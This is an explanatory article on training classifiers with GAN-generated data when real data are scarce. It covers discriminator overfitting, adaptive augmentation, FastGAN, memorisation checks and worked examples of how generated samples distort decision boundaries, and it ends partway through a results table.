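# GAN-generated training data and classifier robustness when real data is scarce

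## What does it mean to train a robust classifier on GAN samples?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them produces samples resembling real data. People with too few labelled examples to train a good classifier sometimes train a GAN on those examples, use it to generate more, and add these to the training set. Whether this makes the classifier more robust depends on what data the generator was trained on, how well its samples cover the real data, and which kind of robustness one means. A generator trained only on the scarce examples can still help, but only through good built-in assumptions about the data, because it has no other examples to learn from.

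### Classifiers and overfitting

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph of a leaf, and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "healthy" or "diseased". Training adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a training set. This determines the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the output changes from one class to another. A test set of labelled examples not used in training shows how good the boundary is.

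That separation is easier to break than it seems. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) audited a public collection of brain scans and found that 104 of its 5,000 training images were also in its test set. These duplicates had to be removed from the classifiers' training data before any accuracy figure was very meaningful.

A large network can fit 200 labelled photographs perfectly and still perform poorly on new ones. If the photographer shot the diseased leaves on cloudy days, a grey background predicts the label in these photographs as well as a brown spot does. A classifier that relies on the background is overfitting, because it has learned an accident of the training set that does not hold elsewhere. Many decision boundaries separate the 200 images without error, and more real images would rule out the bad ones. Researchers use GAN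 augmentation in the hope that generated images can rule out some of them too.

### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. The generator G turns a vector z of random noise into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same score, V:

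$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\log D(x)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, taken over noise vectors z from a fixed noise distribution p_z in the first term and over real images x from the data distribution p_data in the second. log D(x) is highest when D gives real images values near 1, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is highest when D gives generated images values near 0. Training adjusts D's parameters to raise V and G's parameters to lower it.

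For a fixed generator whose samples have distribution p_g, the best discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)). Substituting this into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the generator does best when p_g equals p_data, and the best discriminator then returns one half for every image.

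Real training only approximates this. Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between one or more updates to D and a single update to G. Early on, D classifies the generator's poor samples as fake with near certainty, which leaves G almost no gradient to follow, so they train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. They acknowledge that their proofs do not apply to actual networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that with neural networks the game is nonconvex on the generator's side and nonconcave on the discriminator's, so the classical convergence guarantees do not hold. A common result is mode collapse, in which the generator leaves out whole kinds of image.

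The formula contains p_data, which is unknown, so training averages over the available images instead. With only 200 images, if both networks had unlimited capacity and played this version of the game perfectly, the generator would end up reproducing only those images, each with probability 1/200.

### Attaching labels

The GAN objective doesn't include classes, but a classifier needs labelled examples. The simplest fix is to train one GAN per class. Noriega Cedeño trained twelve, one for each combination of four diagnoses (including "no tumour") and three viewing planes. These GANs needed no labels because each was trained on only one kind of scan. Each had a narrower distribution to learn, but only a few hundred training images.

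Alternatively, a single conditional GAN can serve every class. In Mirza and Osindero's *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), both networks receive the label y as an extra input, so D(x) becomes D(x|y) and G(z) becomes G(z|y) in the formula above. Given the label "diseased", the generator produces an image of a diseased leaf, and the discriminator judges whether it is a real one. Because the classes share one network, what it learns about leaves in general from the healthy ones can carry over to the diseased ones. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a variant, the auxiliary-classifier GAN, whose discriminator also predicts the class and whose generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies correctly.

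Under either scheme, the label on a generated image is the class someone requested, and no one has checked that the image matches it.

### Adding the samples

Suppose a plant pathologist has 100 training images of healthy leaves and 100 of diseased ones, plus a separate test set of real images. She trains a conditional GAN only on the 200 training images, then uses it to generate 500 images of each class. Adding these 1,000 generated images to the 200 real ones gives her 1,200 training images. The mixing ratio, the number of generated images per real image, is 5. She then trains a classifier from scratch on the combined set and measures its accuracy on the test set.

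Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, describe such a pool as draws from a blend of two distributions:

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,P + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,G$$

Here P is the distribution of real labelled images, G is the generator's distribution (no longer the network itself), and α is the mixing ratio. At α = 5, generated leaf images carry five sixths of the weight, so an error that the generator makes consistently has a large effect on training. Kua and Song tried ratios from 0.2 to 8, though with generators other than GANs. Noriega Cedeño used only 1 and 2.

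A classifier trained on the pool may outperform one trained on the 200 real images alone partly because it trains for longer. With batches of 20 images, one pass through the real set takes 10 parameter updates, while one pass through the pool takes 60. Over 100 passes, the classifier trained on the pool gets 6,000 updates and the other gets 1,000. Noriega Cedeño matched the number of updates for one of three classifiers to remove this effect.

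Ordinary augmentation, which flips, crops or recolours the real images, is the more demanding comparison. *A Comprehensive Survey for Generative Data Augmentation* (Chen, Yan and Zhu, 2023) treats generative augmentation as an offshoot of it, and both enlarge the training set. But someone who flips a photograph of a diseased leaf already knows that the flipped leaf is diseased, whereas a GAN has to infer from 200 images which changes preserve the class. It might learn variation that no one could write down as a rule, such as the range of shapes that the spots take, but it might also learn changes that alter the class. Kua and Song therefore ran a baseline that replaced the generated images with the same number of transformed real ones, which is the right way to test whether the generator was worth training.

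### Four things called robustness

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, concluded that robustness is ill-defined. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) observes that different communities' understandings of the term overlap only a little. At least four outcomes are called robustness, and an experiment on GAN augmentation may measure any of them.

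The least demanding sense of robustness is accuracy on new data of the same kind, such as new leaves from the same field photographed with the same camera. Most people would call this generalisation, and *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) reserves "robustness" for stability that extends to data from a different distribution. Still, a small training set threatens this kind of accuracy most directly.

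Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to fool the classifier. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

$$R_{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

For each image x with true label y, an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, and picks the altered image x′ that gives the classifier f the greatest loss ℓ. The robust risk is the average of these worst-case losses. Experimenters usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack they tried. A stronger attack can only lower that figure, so testing with a weak one can overstate the classifier's robustness. The "adversarial" in GAN refers instead to the contest between generator and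 discriminator, a difference that Goodfellow and colleagues explained in their original paper.

Accuracy under distribution shift is how well the classifier performs when conditions differ from those in the training data, with no attacker involved. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and drift over time among the causes. For the pathologist's classifier, a shift occurs when a colleague uses it on a different phone or on a sunny day.

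Robustness can also mean accuracy on rare classes, which has to be measured separately because overall accuracy barely reflects it. One of Kua and Song's medical datasets has 6,306 training images, of which 72 belong to the rarest class. If the test set has similar proportions, a classifier that never predicted that class would lose only about one percentage point of overall accuracy.

Improving one of these outcomes doesn't necessarily improve the others. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared classifiers' robustness to artificial corruptions and adversarial attacks with their robustness to naturally occurring changes of dataset. The measures were largely uncorrelated. The strongest correlation was 0.61, between robustness to corruptions and robustness on one test set built from video. Improving one outcome can even worsen another. *Explicit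 Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that training against adversarial attacks can make a classifier rely more on spurious features (the cloudy background would be one). A claim that GAN samples "improve robustness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

### No new observations

It isn't obvious why GAN samples should help with any of this, because they add images without adding real observations. The pathologist has 1,200 images after running the GAN, but she has photographed only 200 leaves.

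Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, turn this complaint into a theorem. Let θ stand for the unknown distribution that produced a real sample X, and let S be a synthetic sample from a generator fitted to X alone. Fisher information, written I, measures how sharply data pin down θ. Then

$$I_{X,S}(\theta) = I_X(\theta)$$

The probability of getting both X and S given θ is the probability of X given θ times the probability of S given X. The second factor doesn't involve θ, because S depends only on the generator, and the generator depends only on X. So once we have X, S adds no information about θ, however large S is. The same is true of the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one with replacement. A million bootstrap draws from 200 measurements provide no more information about θ than the 200 measurements themselves.

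Such samples still help sometimes. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, another kind of generator, on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion. Statistics computed from its samples were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation. Huang and colleagues accept the same information limit and liken sampling from a generator to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. The gain in accuracy therefore needs an explanation.

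The benefit came from bias. The information limit sets a minimum error for unbiased estimates, meaning those that are right on average, but a biased estimate can have a lower error. If a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, the unbiased estimate of its chance of heads is 100%. Moving that estimate towards one half makes it more accurate for nearly every real coin, without another toss. Huang and colleagues argue that a fitted generator works like this, smoothing out the quirks of a small sample but adding some systematic error. Drawing more samples from the generator removes the sampling noise but not the generator's own errors, so the benefit levels off.

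A GAN that only copies its training set looks worse than useless to train. Its samples would be bootstrap draws, and Huang and colleagues point out that such draws can at best match the original data. *Synthetic Data* (2022) notes that generated samples must differ enough from the originals to be useful, and for our purpose they must also differ in ways that help the classifier.

Whether GAN samples help or hurt the classifier depends on the assumptions built into the networks. A generator is a continuous function, so a path between two noise vectors gives a path between two images. Goodfellow and colleagues show handwritten digits gradually changing into one another along such paths. If the images between two diseased leaves also look like diseased leaves, they fill a gap in the training set with plausible examples, but if they don't look like real plants, the classifier trains on meaningless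 images with confident labels.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, give this idea a precise form for a simple kind of regression. They choose the function f that minimises

$$(1-w)\,E(f) + w\,\|f-g\|^2$$

Here E(f) is the average squared error of f on the real examples. The other term measures how far f is from g, the function behind the synthetic data, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. If g = 0, this becomes ridge regression, a standard way to reduce overfitting by pulling f towards zero. Training on synthetic data is also a form of regularisation, which means constraining a model so that it overfits less, but it pulls f towards g instead. This works better than pulling f towards zero when g is roughly right, but too strong a pull raises the error again. A deep classifier is very different from this regression, so the formula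 is a guide to how GAN samples affect one, not a proof.

The information argument limits what 200 images contain, but an ordinary training run may not extract all of it, so GAN samples could still help a classifier. The classifier that relied on the grey background, for example, failed to use the brown spots in the same images. Dale and colleagues are sceptical about using synthetic data to boost a sample for statistical inference, but they accept that augmentation may be the only way to get prior knowledge into a black-box model.

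### When the generator has seen other data

All of this assumes that the generator learned from the scarce data alone, but many generators also learn from other data. Chen and colleagues' definition of generative augmentation covers both generators trained from scratch on the target dataset and generators pre-trained on large outside collections, which are quite different experiments. If the pathologist uses a generator pre-trained on a million photographs of plants, its samples can contain information about leaves that her 200 images do not. The theorem does not rule this out, because the generator is no longer a function of her data alone.

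Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call the from-scratch pipeline information-closed and the other kind information-open. They had language models in mind, but the formal argument is general. A pipeline is open when an outside signal carries information about the task beyond what the dataset holds. That signal can come from pre-training data or from an expert who rejects generated leaves that look wrong, since each rejection adds a little of what the expert knows.

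Outside data can easily enter a pipeline unnoticed. Noriega Cedeño trained each generator on a few hundred scans, but in some experiments then filtered the samples using features from InceptionV3, an image network that other people had trained on a large set of everyday photographs. This filtering brings in less outside information than a pre-trained generator would, but it means that the filtered results do not come from a fully closed pipeline.

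The two cases also call for different controls. A generator trained only on the scarce data should be compared with ordinary augmentation and other regularisation, which work from the same 200 images. A pre-trained generator should be compared with direct use of the outside data it was trained on. Kua and Song cite work on natural-image benchmarks in which real images retrieved from the generator's pre-training data matched or beat the generated ones. The gain in those experiments could therefore have come from the outside photographs, which can be used without a generator.

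## What does a GAN learn from only a few images?

With only a few hundred real images, GAN training often fails before the networks' built-in assumptions can help, because the discriminator overfits.

### How the discriminator overfits

The discriminator is itself a classifier, with two classes, "real" and "generated". The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about leaves only from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each generated image so that it scores as more real. Early in training, the generated images are shapeless, and the discriminator can separate them from photographs by broad features such as colour and outline. The gradient then moves the generated images towards leaf-like colours and outlines.

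Later in training, the discriminator can tell real images from generated ones by memorising the 200 photographs. If it scores each of them near 1 and everything else near 0, a convincing new leaf scores as badly as a green smear. No small change to either image improves its score, so the gradient carries almost no information about leaves. The generator may drift towards copying the training images, or its samples may get worse until training collapses.

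In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN, on 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The discriminator's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on its training images and fell below 30% on held-out ones, which is worse than guessing. Even with all 50,000 photographs, the gap between the two accuracies kept growing.

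The breakdown shows in several ways during training. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, a GAN for photorealistic images, on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. For every subset, the FID, a distance between real and generated image sets (lower is better), fell at first and then rose, and the rise began earlier with fewer images. Around the same point, the discriminator's scores for real and generated images, which had overlapped, drifted apart, and it began to score held-out photographs like generated ones. Both teams saved the networks at intervals and reported the snapshot with the best FID, which limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause.

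### Transforming the discriminator's images

Ordinary augmentation, the usual remedy for an overfitting classifier, can make a GAN's images worse. When Zhao and colleagues transformed only the real images, the generator learned to reproduce the transforms, including blank squares and odd colours, and BigGAN's FID on the full CIFAR-10 worsened from 9.59 to 49.38. When they transformed both real and generated images, but only while updating the discriminator, the FID reached 126.96. The discriminator then correctly classified over 90% of transformed images but fewer than 10% of the untransformed generated images, which were the only images used to update the generator.

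Their method, DiffAugment, applies the random transform T everywhere:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_x[f(-D(T(x)))] + \mathbb{E}_z[f(D(T(G(z))))]$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_z[f(-D(T(G(z))))]$$

Here D returns an unbounded score, with positive values meaning "real". Each network minimises its own loss, and f(u) can be log(1 + eᵘ). T has to be differentiable because the generator's gradient passes back through it. Zhao and colleagues used small shifts, a blanked-out square, and changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. The FID improved slightly on full CIFAR-10, to 8.59, and from 39.78 to 22.40 with a tenth of the data.

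Karras and colleagues worked out when a generator can learn to make clean images even though the discriminator rarely receives one. If 𝒯 is the operation that takes a distribution of images to the distribution of their transformed versions, training pushes 𝒯p_g towards 𝒯p_data. When 𝒯 is invertible, these can be equal only if p_g = p_data, in which case the transformations don't appear in the generated images. 𝒯 can be invertible even if the individual images can't be restored. For example, blacking out 90% of the images at random is invertible in this sense, because one can work out the original distribution from the remaining 10%.

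Rotation shows how a leak arises. Suppose every real photograph is upright and T, with probability p, turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. If a share q of the generated images is upright before T, the upright share afterwards is

$$(1-p)\,q + \frac{p}{4}$$

At p = 1, one quarter of the images are upright whatever q is, so the discriminator cannot detect a generator that makes sideways leaves. At p = 0.5, 62.5% of real images come out upright, compared with 37.5% from a generator that makes half its leaves sideways, and this difference is easy to detect. At p = 0.9, the figures are 32.5% and 27.5%, and a finite sample may not reveal the difference, although the transform is still invertible in theory. Karras and colleagues found that leaks were unlikely in practice below p = 0.8.

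Leaked transforms do more harm in training data than in art. If a colour change leaks into the generated images, the plant pathologist's generator may produce brownish leaves labelled "healthy". Noriega Cedeño restricted the transforms for the brain-scan generators according to viewing plane, because a leaked orientation could be anatomically impossible.

### Setting the strength automatically

The best p depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 faces, strong transforms worked best. With 140,000 (the full collection plus mirror images), every kind of transform did harm. Adaptive discriminator augmentation, or ADA, adjusts p during training instead, using the signal

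$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

The overfitting measure r_t is the average sign of the discriminator's scores on training images. It is near 0 when the discriminator cannot distinguish real images from generated ones, and 1 when every training image gets a positive score. Karras and colleagues start with p, the probability of applying each augmentation, at 0 and check r_t every four batches. They raise p by a small step if r_t exceeds 0.6, which means that more than 80% of the training images have positive scores, and lower it otherwise. An alternative measure compares training images with held-out ones, but it requires setting aside real images that are already scarce.

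StyleGAN2 with this mechanism is called StyleGAN2-ADA. The table gives FIDs for faces at 256 × 256 pixels. The figures for the first two methods come from Karras and colleagues, and those for DiffAugment come from Zhao and colleagues. Each FID compares 50,000 generated images with the whole collection, regardless of how many images the GAN trained on.

| Training images | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2 + ADA | StyleGAN2 + DiffAugment |
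|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 | 25.66 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 | 10.45 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 | 7.86 |
| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 | 5.05 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 | – |
| 140,000 | 3.71 | 3.81 | – |

Training on 5,000 faces with ADA gave a better FID than training on 30,000 without it. ADA and Zhao and colleagues' augmentation method perform about equally well. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues also mirrored the real images, and their plain StyleGAN2 already reached an FID of 62.16 with 1,000 faces.

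Other kinds of regularisation helped much less. On 2,000 faces, Karras and colleagues got an FID of 16.49 with ADA and 56.49 with the best of the seven alternatives they tuned. They also found that shrinking the discriminator generally hurt. Zhao and colleagues found that shrinking both of BigGAN's networks helped on a tenth of CIFAR-10, but BigGAN did better with DiffAugment than without it at every size.

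ADA also has a limit, well above the pathologist's 200 images. With 2,000 faces, p rose past the safe level until ADA applied the transforms almost all the time, and the FID began to worsen once p passed about 0.5. Karras and colleagues claim good results from "a few thousand training images", which is scarce data for a GAN but would be plenty for many classifiers.

### FastGAN

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faster and Stabilized GAN Training for High-fidelity Few-shot Image Synthesis*, redesigned the networks for smaller datasets. Their FastGAN has a light generator, with a single convolutional layer at each resolution. Its skip-layer excitation modules connect distant layers:

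$$y = F(x_{\text{low}}) \cdot x_{\text{high}}$$

Here x_low is a coarse grid of features from early in the generator, say 8 × 8, and x_high is a fine grid from much later, say 128 × 128. F reduces the coarse grid to one number per feature channel, and multiplying by these numbers strengthens or weakens each channel of the fine grid. This gives the gradient a short route back to the early layers and adds little computation.

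The other change makes memorising harder by adding a reconstruction error to the discriminator's loss. While the discriminator learns to separate real from generated images, small decoder networks learn to reconstruct the real images from its internal features. A discriminator that recognised each photograph by a single patch would have a high reconstruction error, because reconstruction needs information about the whole image.

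Liu and colleagues tested FastGAN's parts separately on 160 photographs of cat faces. A baseline with differentiable augmentation had an FID of 150.3. Adding the skip-layer modules lowered it to 72.97, and adding only the discriminator's decoders lowered it to 36.74. Using both gave 35.11, so the change to the discriminator mattered most. StyleGAN2 with DiffAugment reached 42.44 on the same photographs and took 20 hours to train, compared with five for FastGAN on the same graphics card.

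FastGAN's small design lowers image quality when data are plentiful. On all 70,000 faces, its FID was 12.38, against 4.4 for StyleGAN2. FastGAN also performs poorly on some tiny datasets. With 60 photographs of shells, its FID was 155.47, though StyleGAN2's was worse, at 241.37.

FastGAN takes no class labels, so a user has to train a separate model for each class or choose a conditional variant such as cF-GAN, which *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) lists. FastGAN is still used. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) tests it on rare pet breeds, and *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports generating 10,000 aphid images and screening them by eye before training a classifier. This screening adds some information that did not come from the GAN's training images.

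### Starting from other data

Another remedy is to fine-tune a GAN that has already trained on a large collection. Unlike ADA and FastGAN, this brings in external data.

Fine-tuning can help a lot. Karras and colleagues trained GANs with ADA on 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum and measured the results with KID, which is similar to FID but lacks its small-sample bias. Starting from the FFHQ face generator instead of from scratch improved KID from 2.41 to 0.81 (in thousandths). On 1,944 crops of breast-cancer tissue, the same starting point made KID slightly worse, at 3.36 compared with 2.88 from scratch. Freezing part of the discriminator during fine-tuning lowered it to 1.91.

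Researchers disagree about what makes a good pre-training dataset. Karras and colleagues concluded that its diversity matters more than its subject, because a GAN pre-trained on dogs adapted to human faces as well as one pre-trained on celebrities did. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a face generator on sets of 100 photographs. With DiffAugment used in both cases, fine-tuning beat training from scratch for Barack Obama (35.75 against 46.87) but did worse for pandas (14.50 against 12.06). They and Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how similar the content is to the pre-training images. But the panda result fits either explanation, because a dataset of faces is both unlike pandas and not very diverse.

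Fine-tuning on very few images can also reduce the diversity that made the pre-trained generator attractive. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes a comparison in which some adaptation methods kept the source's diversity but made poorer target images, while others made good target images with far less diversity.

Yamaguchi, Kanai and Eda (2020), in *Effective Data Augmentation with Multi-Domain Learning GANs*, cite an example of how much fine-tuning still depends on the target data. A GAN pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, reached an FID of 18.5 on bedrooms with a million target images and 93.4 with a thousand. They train on both datasets at once instead. Each network minimises

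$$L = \alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{outer}}$$

with α = 0.5 by default. The GAN is conditional, and the two datasets have separate class labels, so after training one can request only target classes. Because both sets of classes share the network's parameters, features that it learns from the outer images can shape the target ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues choose the outer dataset by combining its FID to the target data with a measure of its diversity. On three classification tasks with 5,000 target images each, their samples gave higher accuracy than those of fine-tuned GANs. That comparison leaves open whether the classifier could have learned more from the outer images directly.

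### Newer GANs

GAN design has advanced since these methods appeared, mostly on large datasets. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which replaces StyleGAN2's many training tricks with a better loss and a more modern network. The loss depends on the difference between D's scores for a real and a generated image. This discourages the generator from moving all its samples just past one boundary, which can cause mode collapse. Two penalties keep D's gradient small, one at real images and the other at generated images. On a test set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, GANs trained with both penalties produced all 1,000 kinds with the new loss and 693 with the classic loss. Without the penalty at generated images, training diverged under either loss. Earlier work had traced this failure to memorised real images.

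R3GAN's FID on the full face collection was 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The pathologist can't infer from these scores how R3GAN would perform if trained on images of 200 leaves. Even a GAN that covers every kind of image in its training data may not produce plausible kinds that the data lacks.

Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, tackle unstable training by pulling the generator's outputs towards those of a copy that uses a running average of its past parameters. This improved another GAN's FID on faces from 3.90 to 3.15, again with the full collection. They prefer to compare the two outputs using a pre-trained image network, which brings in external data.

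Work on small datasets still builds on the older methods. *Generative Hints* (2025) uses ADA to train StyleGAN3, a successor of StyleGAN2. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) proposes varying the images' meaning rather than their pixels. It reports that the method struggles with a few hundred images of widely varying content and may miss part of an imbalanced dataset.

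### Has the generator copied its training set?

A good FID on a small dataset is weak evidence that a GAN has learned anything beyond its training images. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only outputs the training images. With 1,000 faces, its FID was about the same as the 21.29 in the table for StyleGAN2-ADA.

The problem is worse for the sets of 100 images, where Zhao et al. and Liu et al. both measured FID against the training images. A GAN that copied those images perfectly would score close to zero, so a low FID could result from either learning or memorising.

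The most direct check for memorization is to find the training image nearest to each generated one and look for near-duplicates. The result depends on how distance is measured, since a copy shifted by a few pixels can be far from the original when compared pixel by pixel. Zhao and colleagues ran nearest-neighbour tests and also interpolated between generated images. The images changed smoothly, which they took as a sign of little overfitting. This is evidence that the generator can produce more than 100 fixed pictures, but it doesn't show how often a random sample closely resembles a training image.

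Held-out images give a better test. Liu and colleagues trained on 90% of each dataset, then searched for the noise vectors that best reproduced the other 10%. A generator that has only memorised its training set should do this badly. On cats, the baseline GAN's reconstruction error rose from 2.113 to 2.513 as training continued. FastGAN's error was 1.821 at that later point and only 1.897 after twice as much training. So FastGAN could represent unseen cats better than the baseline. But the test used only about 16 of the 160 cat images, and the comparison is with another GAN rather than with FastGAN's error on its own training images.

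### What better samples leave open

Suppose the pathologist's GAN passes all these tests and produces 500 sharp, varied diseased leaves, none of them a copy. Her classifier may already get such leaves right, in which case adding them changes little. It may get other leaves wrong, perhaps those with faint early spots, and the GAN may not produce any of these because hardly any of her 100 diseased leaves had such spots. She would not discover this by looking through the samples. De Mitri and colleagues describe experiments in which GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms tended to leave out people and fences altogether rather than draw them badly.

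Realistic samples can also have the wrong labels, because the discriminator scores the realism of the whole image and gives no special weight to the few brown pixels that distinguish "diseased" from "healthy".

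## How do generated samples move a classifier's decision boundary?

A classifier's decision boundary lies where the training examples change from mostly one class to mostly another. Generated samples change that mix, and they can move the boundary to a worse place if the generator leaves out some kinds of example, makes a class less varied than it really is, or mislabels samples.

### Missing kinds of example

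Suppose 5 of the pathologist's 100 diseased leaves have faint early spots, and 3 of her healthy leaves have harmless blemishes that look much the same. Among the real images, a leaf with such marks is more likely to be diseased, by 5 to 3. Her GAN then generates 500 images of each class. It generates blemished healthy leaves in proportion, adding 15, but because of mode collapse it generates no diseased leaves with faint spots. The pool now has 5 diseased leaves with such marks and 18 healthy ones, so a classifier trained on it will tend to call these leaves healthy. The classifier gets worse at spotting early disease even if every generated image is realistic and correctly labelled.

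Real training images can counter the effect of generated ones on the decision boundary, but a classifier trained only on generated images has nothing to guide it where the generator produces no samples. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that a flexible enough classifier can be almost optimal on the generated data and almost as bad as possible on the real examples that the generator misses. They built such a classifier using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. However, they had to construct it deliberately, and among networks trained in the usual way, those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones.

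### Too little variety

A GAN can produce every kind of example and still make too few unusual ones. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018) named this problem "boundary distortion" in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*. They trained a simple GAN on a 75-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, but the GAN's samples varied much less in some directions than in others.

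A one-dimensional example shows the effect on a classifier. Suppose a single measurement x, such as a leaf's brownness, follows the normal distribution N(−1, 1) for healthy leaves and N(1, 1) for diseased ones, and the classes are equally common. The best rule picks the class with the higher density at x, which puts the boundary at 0. This rule misclassifies Φ(−1) = 15.9% of each class, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

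Now suppose a GAN learns the healthy class perfectly, and learns the right mean for the diseased class but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The two learned densities are equal where

$$e^{-(x+1)^2/2} = 2\,e^{-2(x-1)^2}$$

The factor of 2 is there because a distribution half as wide is twice as tall. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$3x^2 - 10x + 3 - 2\ln 2 = 0$$

whose solutions are x ≈ 0.17 and x ≈ 3.16. The best rule for the learned data calls a leaf diseased only between these two values. The upper boundary looks odd, since the brownest leaves are the most likely to be diseased. But the learned diseased class has such thin tails that, beyond 3.16, even the distant healthy class has a higher density.

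On real leaves, this rule makes the following errors:

- Healthy leaves between the boundaries: Φ(4.16) − Φ(1.17) ≈ 12.1%
- Diseased leaves outside them: Φ(−0.83) + Φ(−2.16) ≈ 20.33% + 1.53% ≈ 21.9%

The average error rate is about 17.0%, only a point higher than before, but the classifier now misses 21.9% of diseased leaves instead of 15.9%. Most of this harm doesn't show up in overall accuracy because the gain in accuracy on healthy leaves offsets much of the loss on diseased ones. The classifier misses only 4.8% of the GAN's own diseased samples, so it would look excellent in a test on generated data.

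In this example, generated leaves replace the real data entirely. If the pathologist instead adds generated leaves to real ones at a mixing ratio of 5, the upper boundary disappears, because even a few real diseased leaves outweigh the healthy class there. The lower boundary recovers only slightly, from 0.17 to about 0.15, and the classifier still misses 19.9% of diseased leaves.

When real data are scarce, even a generator much simpler than a GAN has difficulty learning how spread out the data should be. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (2024) analyses a generator that estimates only means and covariances from real data. When the data have many dimensions relative to the number of examples, the covariance estimate is unreliable, so the generated data differ systematically from the real data.

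### Wrong labels

The harm from wrong labels depends on where they fall. Return to the two true distributions and suppose that a random 20% of generated labels are wrong. If h(x) and d(x) are the healthy and diseased densities, the label "diseased" is more common at x when

$$0.8\,d(x) + 0.2\,h(x) > 0.8\,h(x) + 0.2\,d(x)$$

which is true exactly when d(x) > h(x). The boundary stays at 0. Random errors like these still add noise when there are few samples, but more samples will average it out.

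Suppose instead that the generator labels every healthy leaf between −0.3 and 0 as diseased and labels all other leaves correctly. About 4% of all labels are wrong, but the boundary moves to −0.3. The classifier misclassifies 24.2% of healthy leaves, and drawing more samples from the same generator won't help.

A GAN is more likely to make label errors of this second kind. It can easily add or omit one faint spot, but it is much less likely to draw a leaf covered in brown spots when the requested label is "healthy".

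### Santurkar and colleagues' experiment

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether GANs preserve enough variety to train a classifier. They used five designs that were popular at the time: DCGAN, WGAN, ALI, BEGAN and Improved GAN.

One study tested for mode collapse by training each GAN without labels on datasets with equal numbers of images per class, then using a classifier trained on real images to count the classes in each GAN's images. All the GANs favoured some classes over others. When the dataset contained five kinds of room, some kinds nearly vanished from the generated images, and longer training did not correct the imbalance.

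To measure boundary distortion, they trained a separate GAN on each of two classes, which guarantees that neither class disappears. They generated as many images as there were real ones, trained a classifier on the generated images alone, and tested it on real images. Later work calls this accuracy GAN-train. One task was to tell smiling from unsmiling faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table gives accuracy on real test images and "labels judged correct", which is how often a classifier trained on real images agreed with the label, both as percentages.

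| Training data | Labels judged correct | Linear classifier | Linear, ten times the samples | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156,160 real images | 92.4 | 85.6 | – | 92.4 |
| 1/64 of them (2,440) | – | 85.0 | – | 87.8 |
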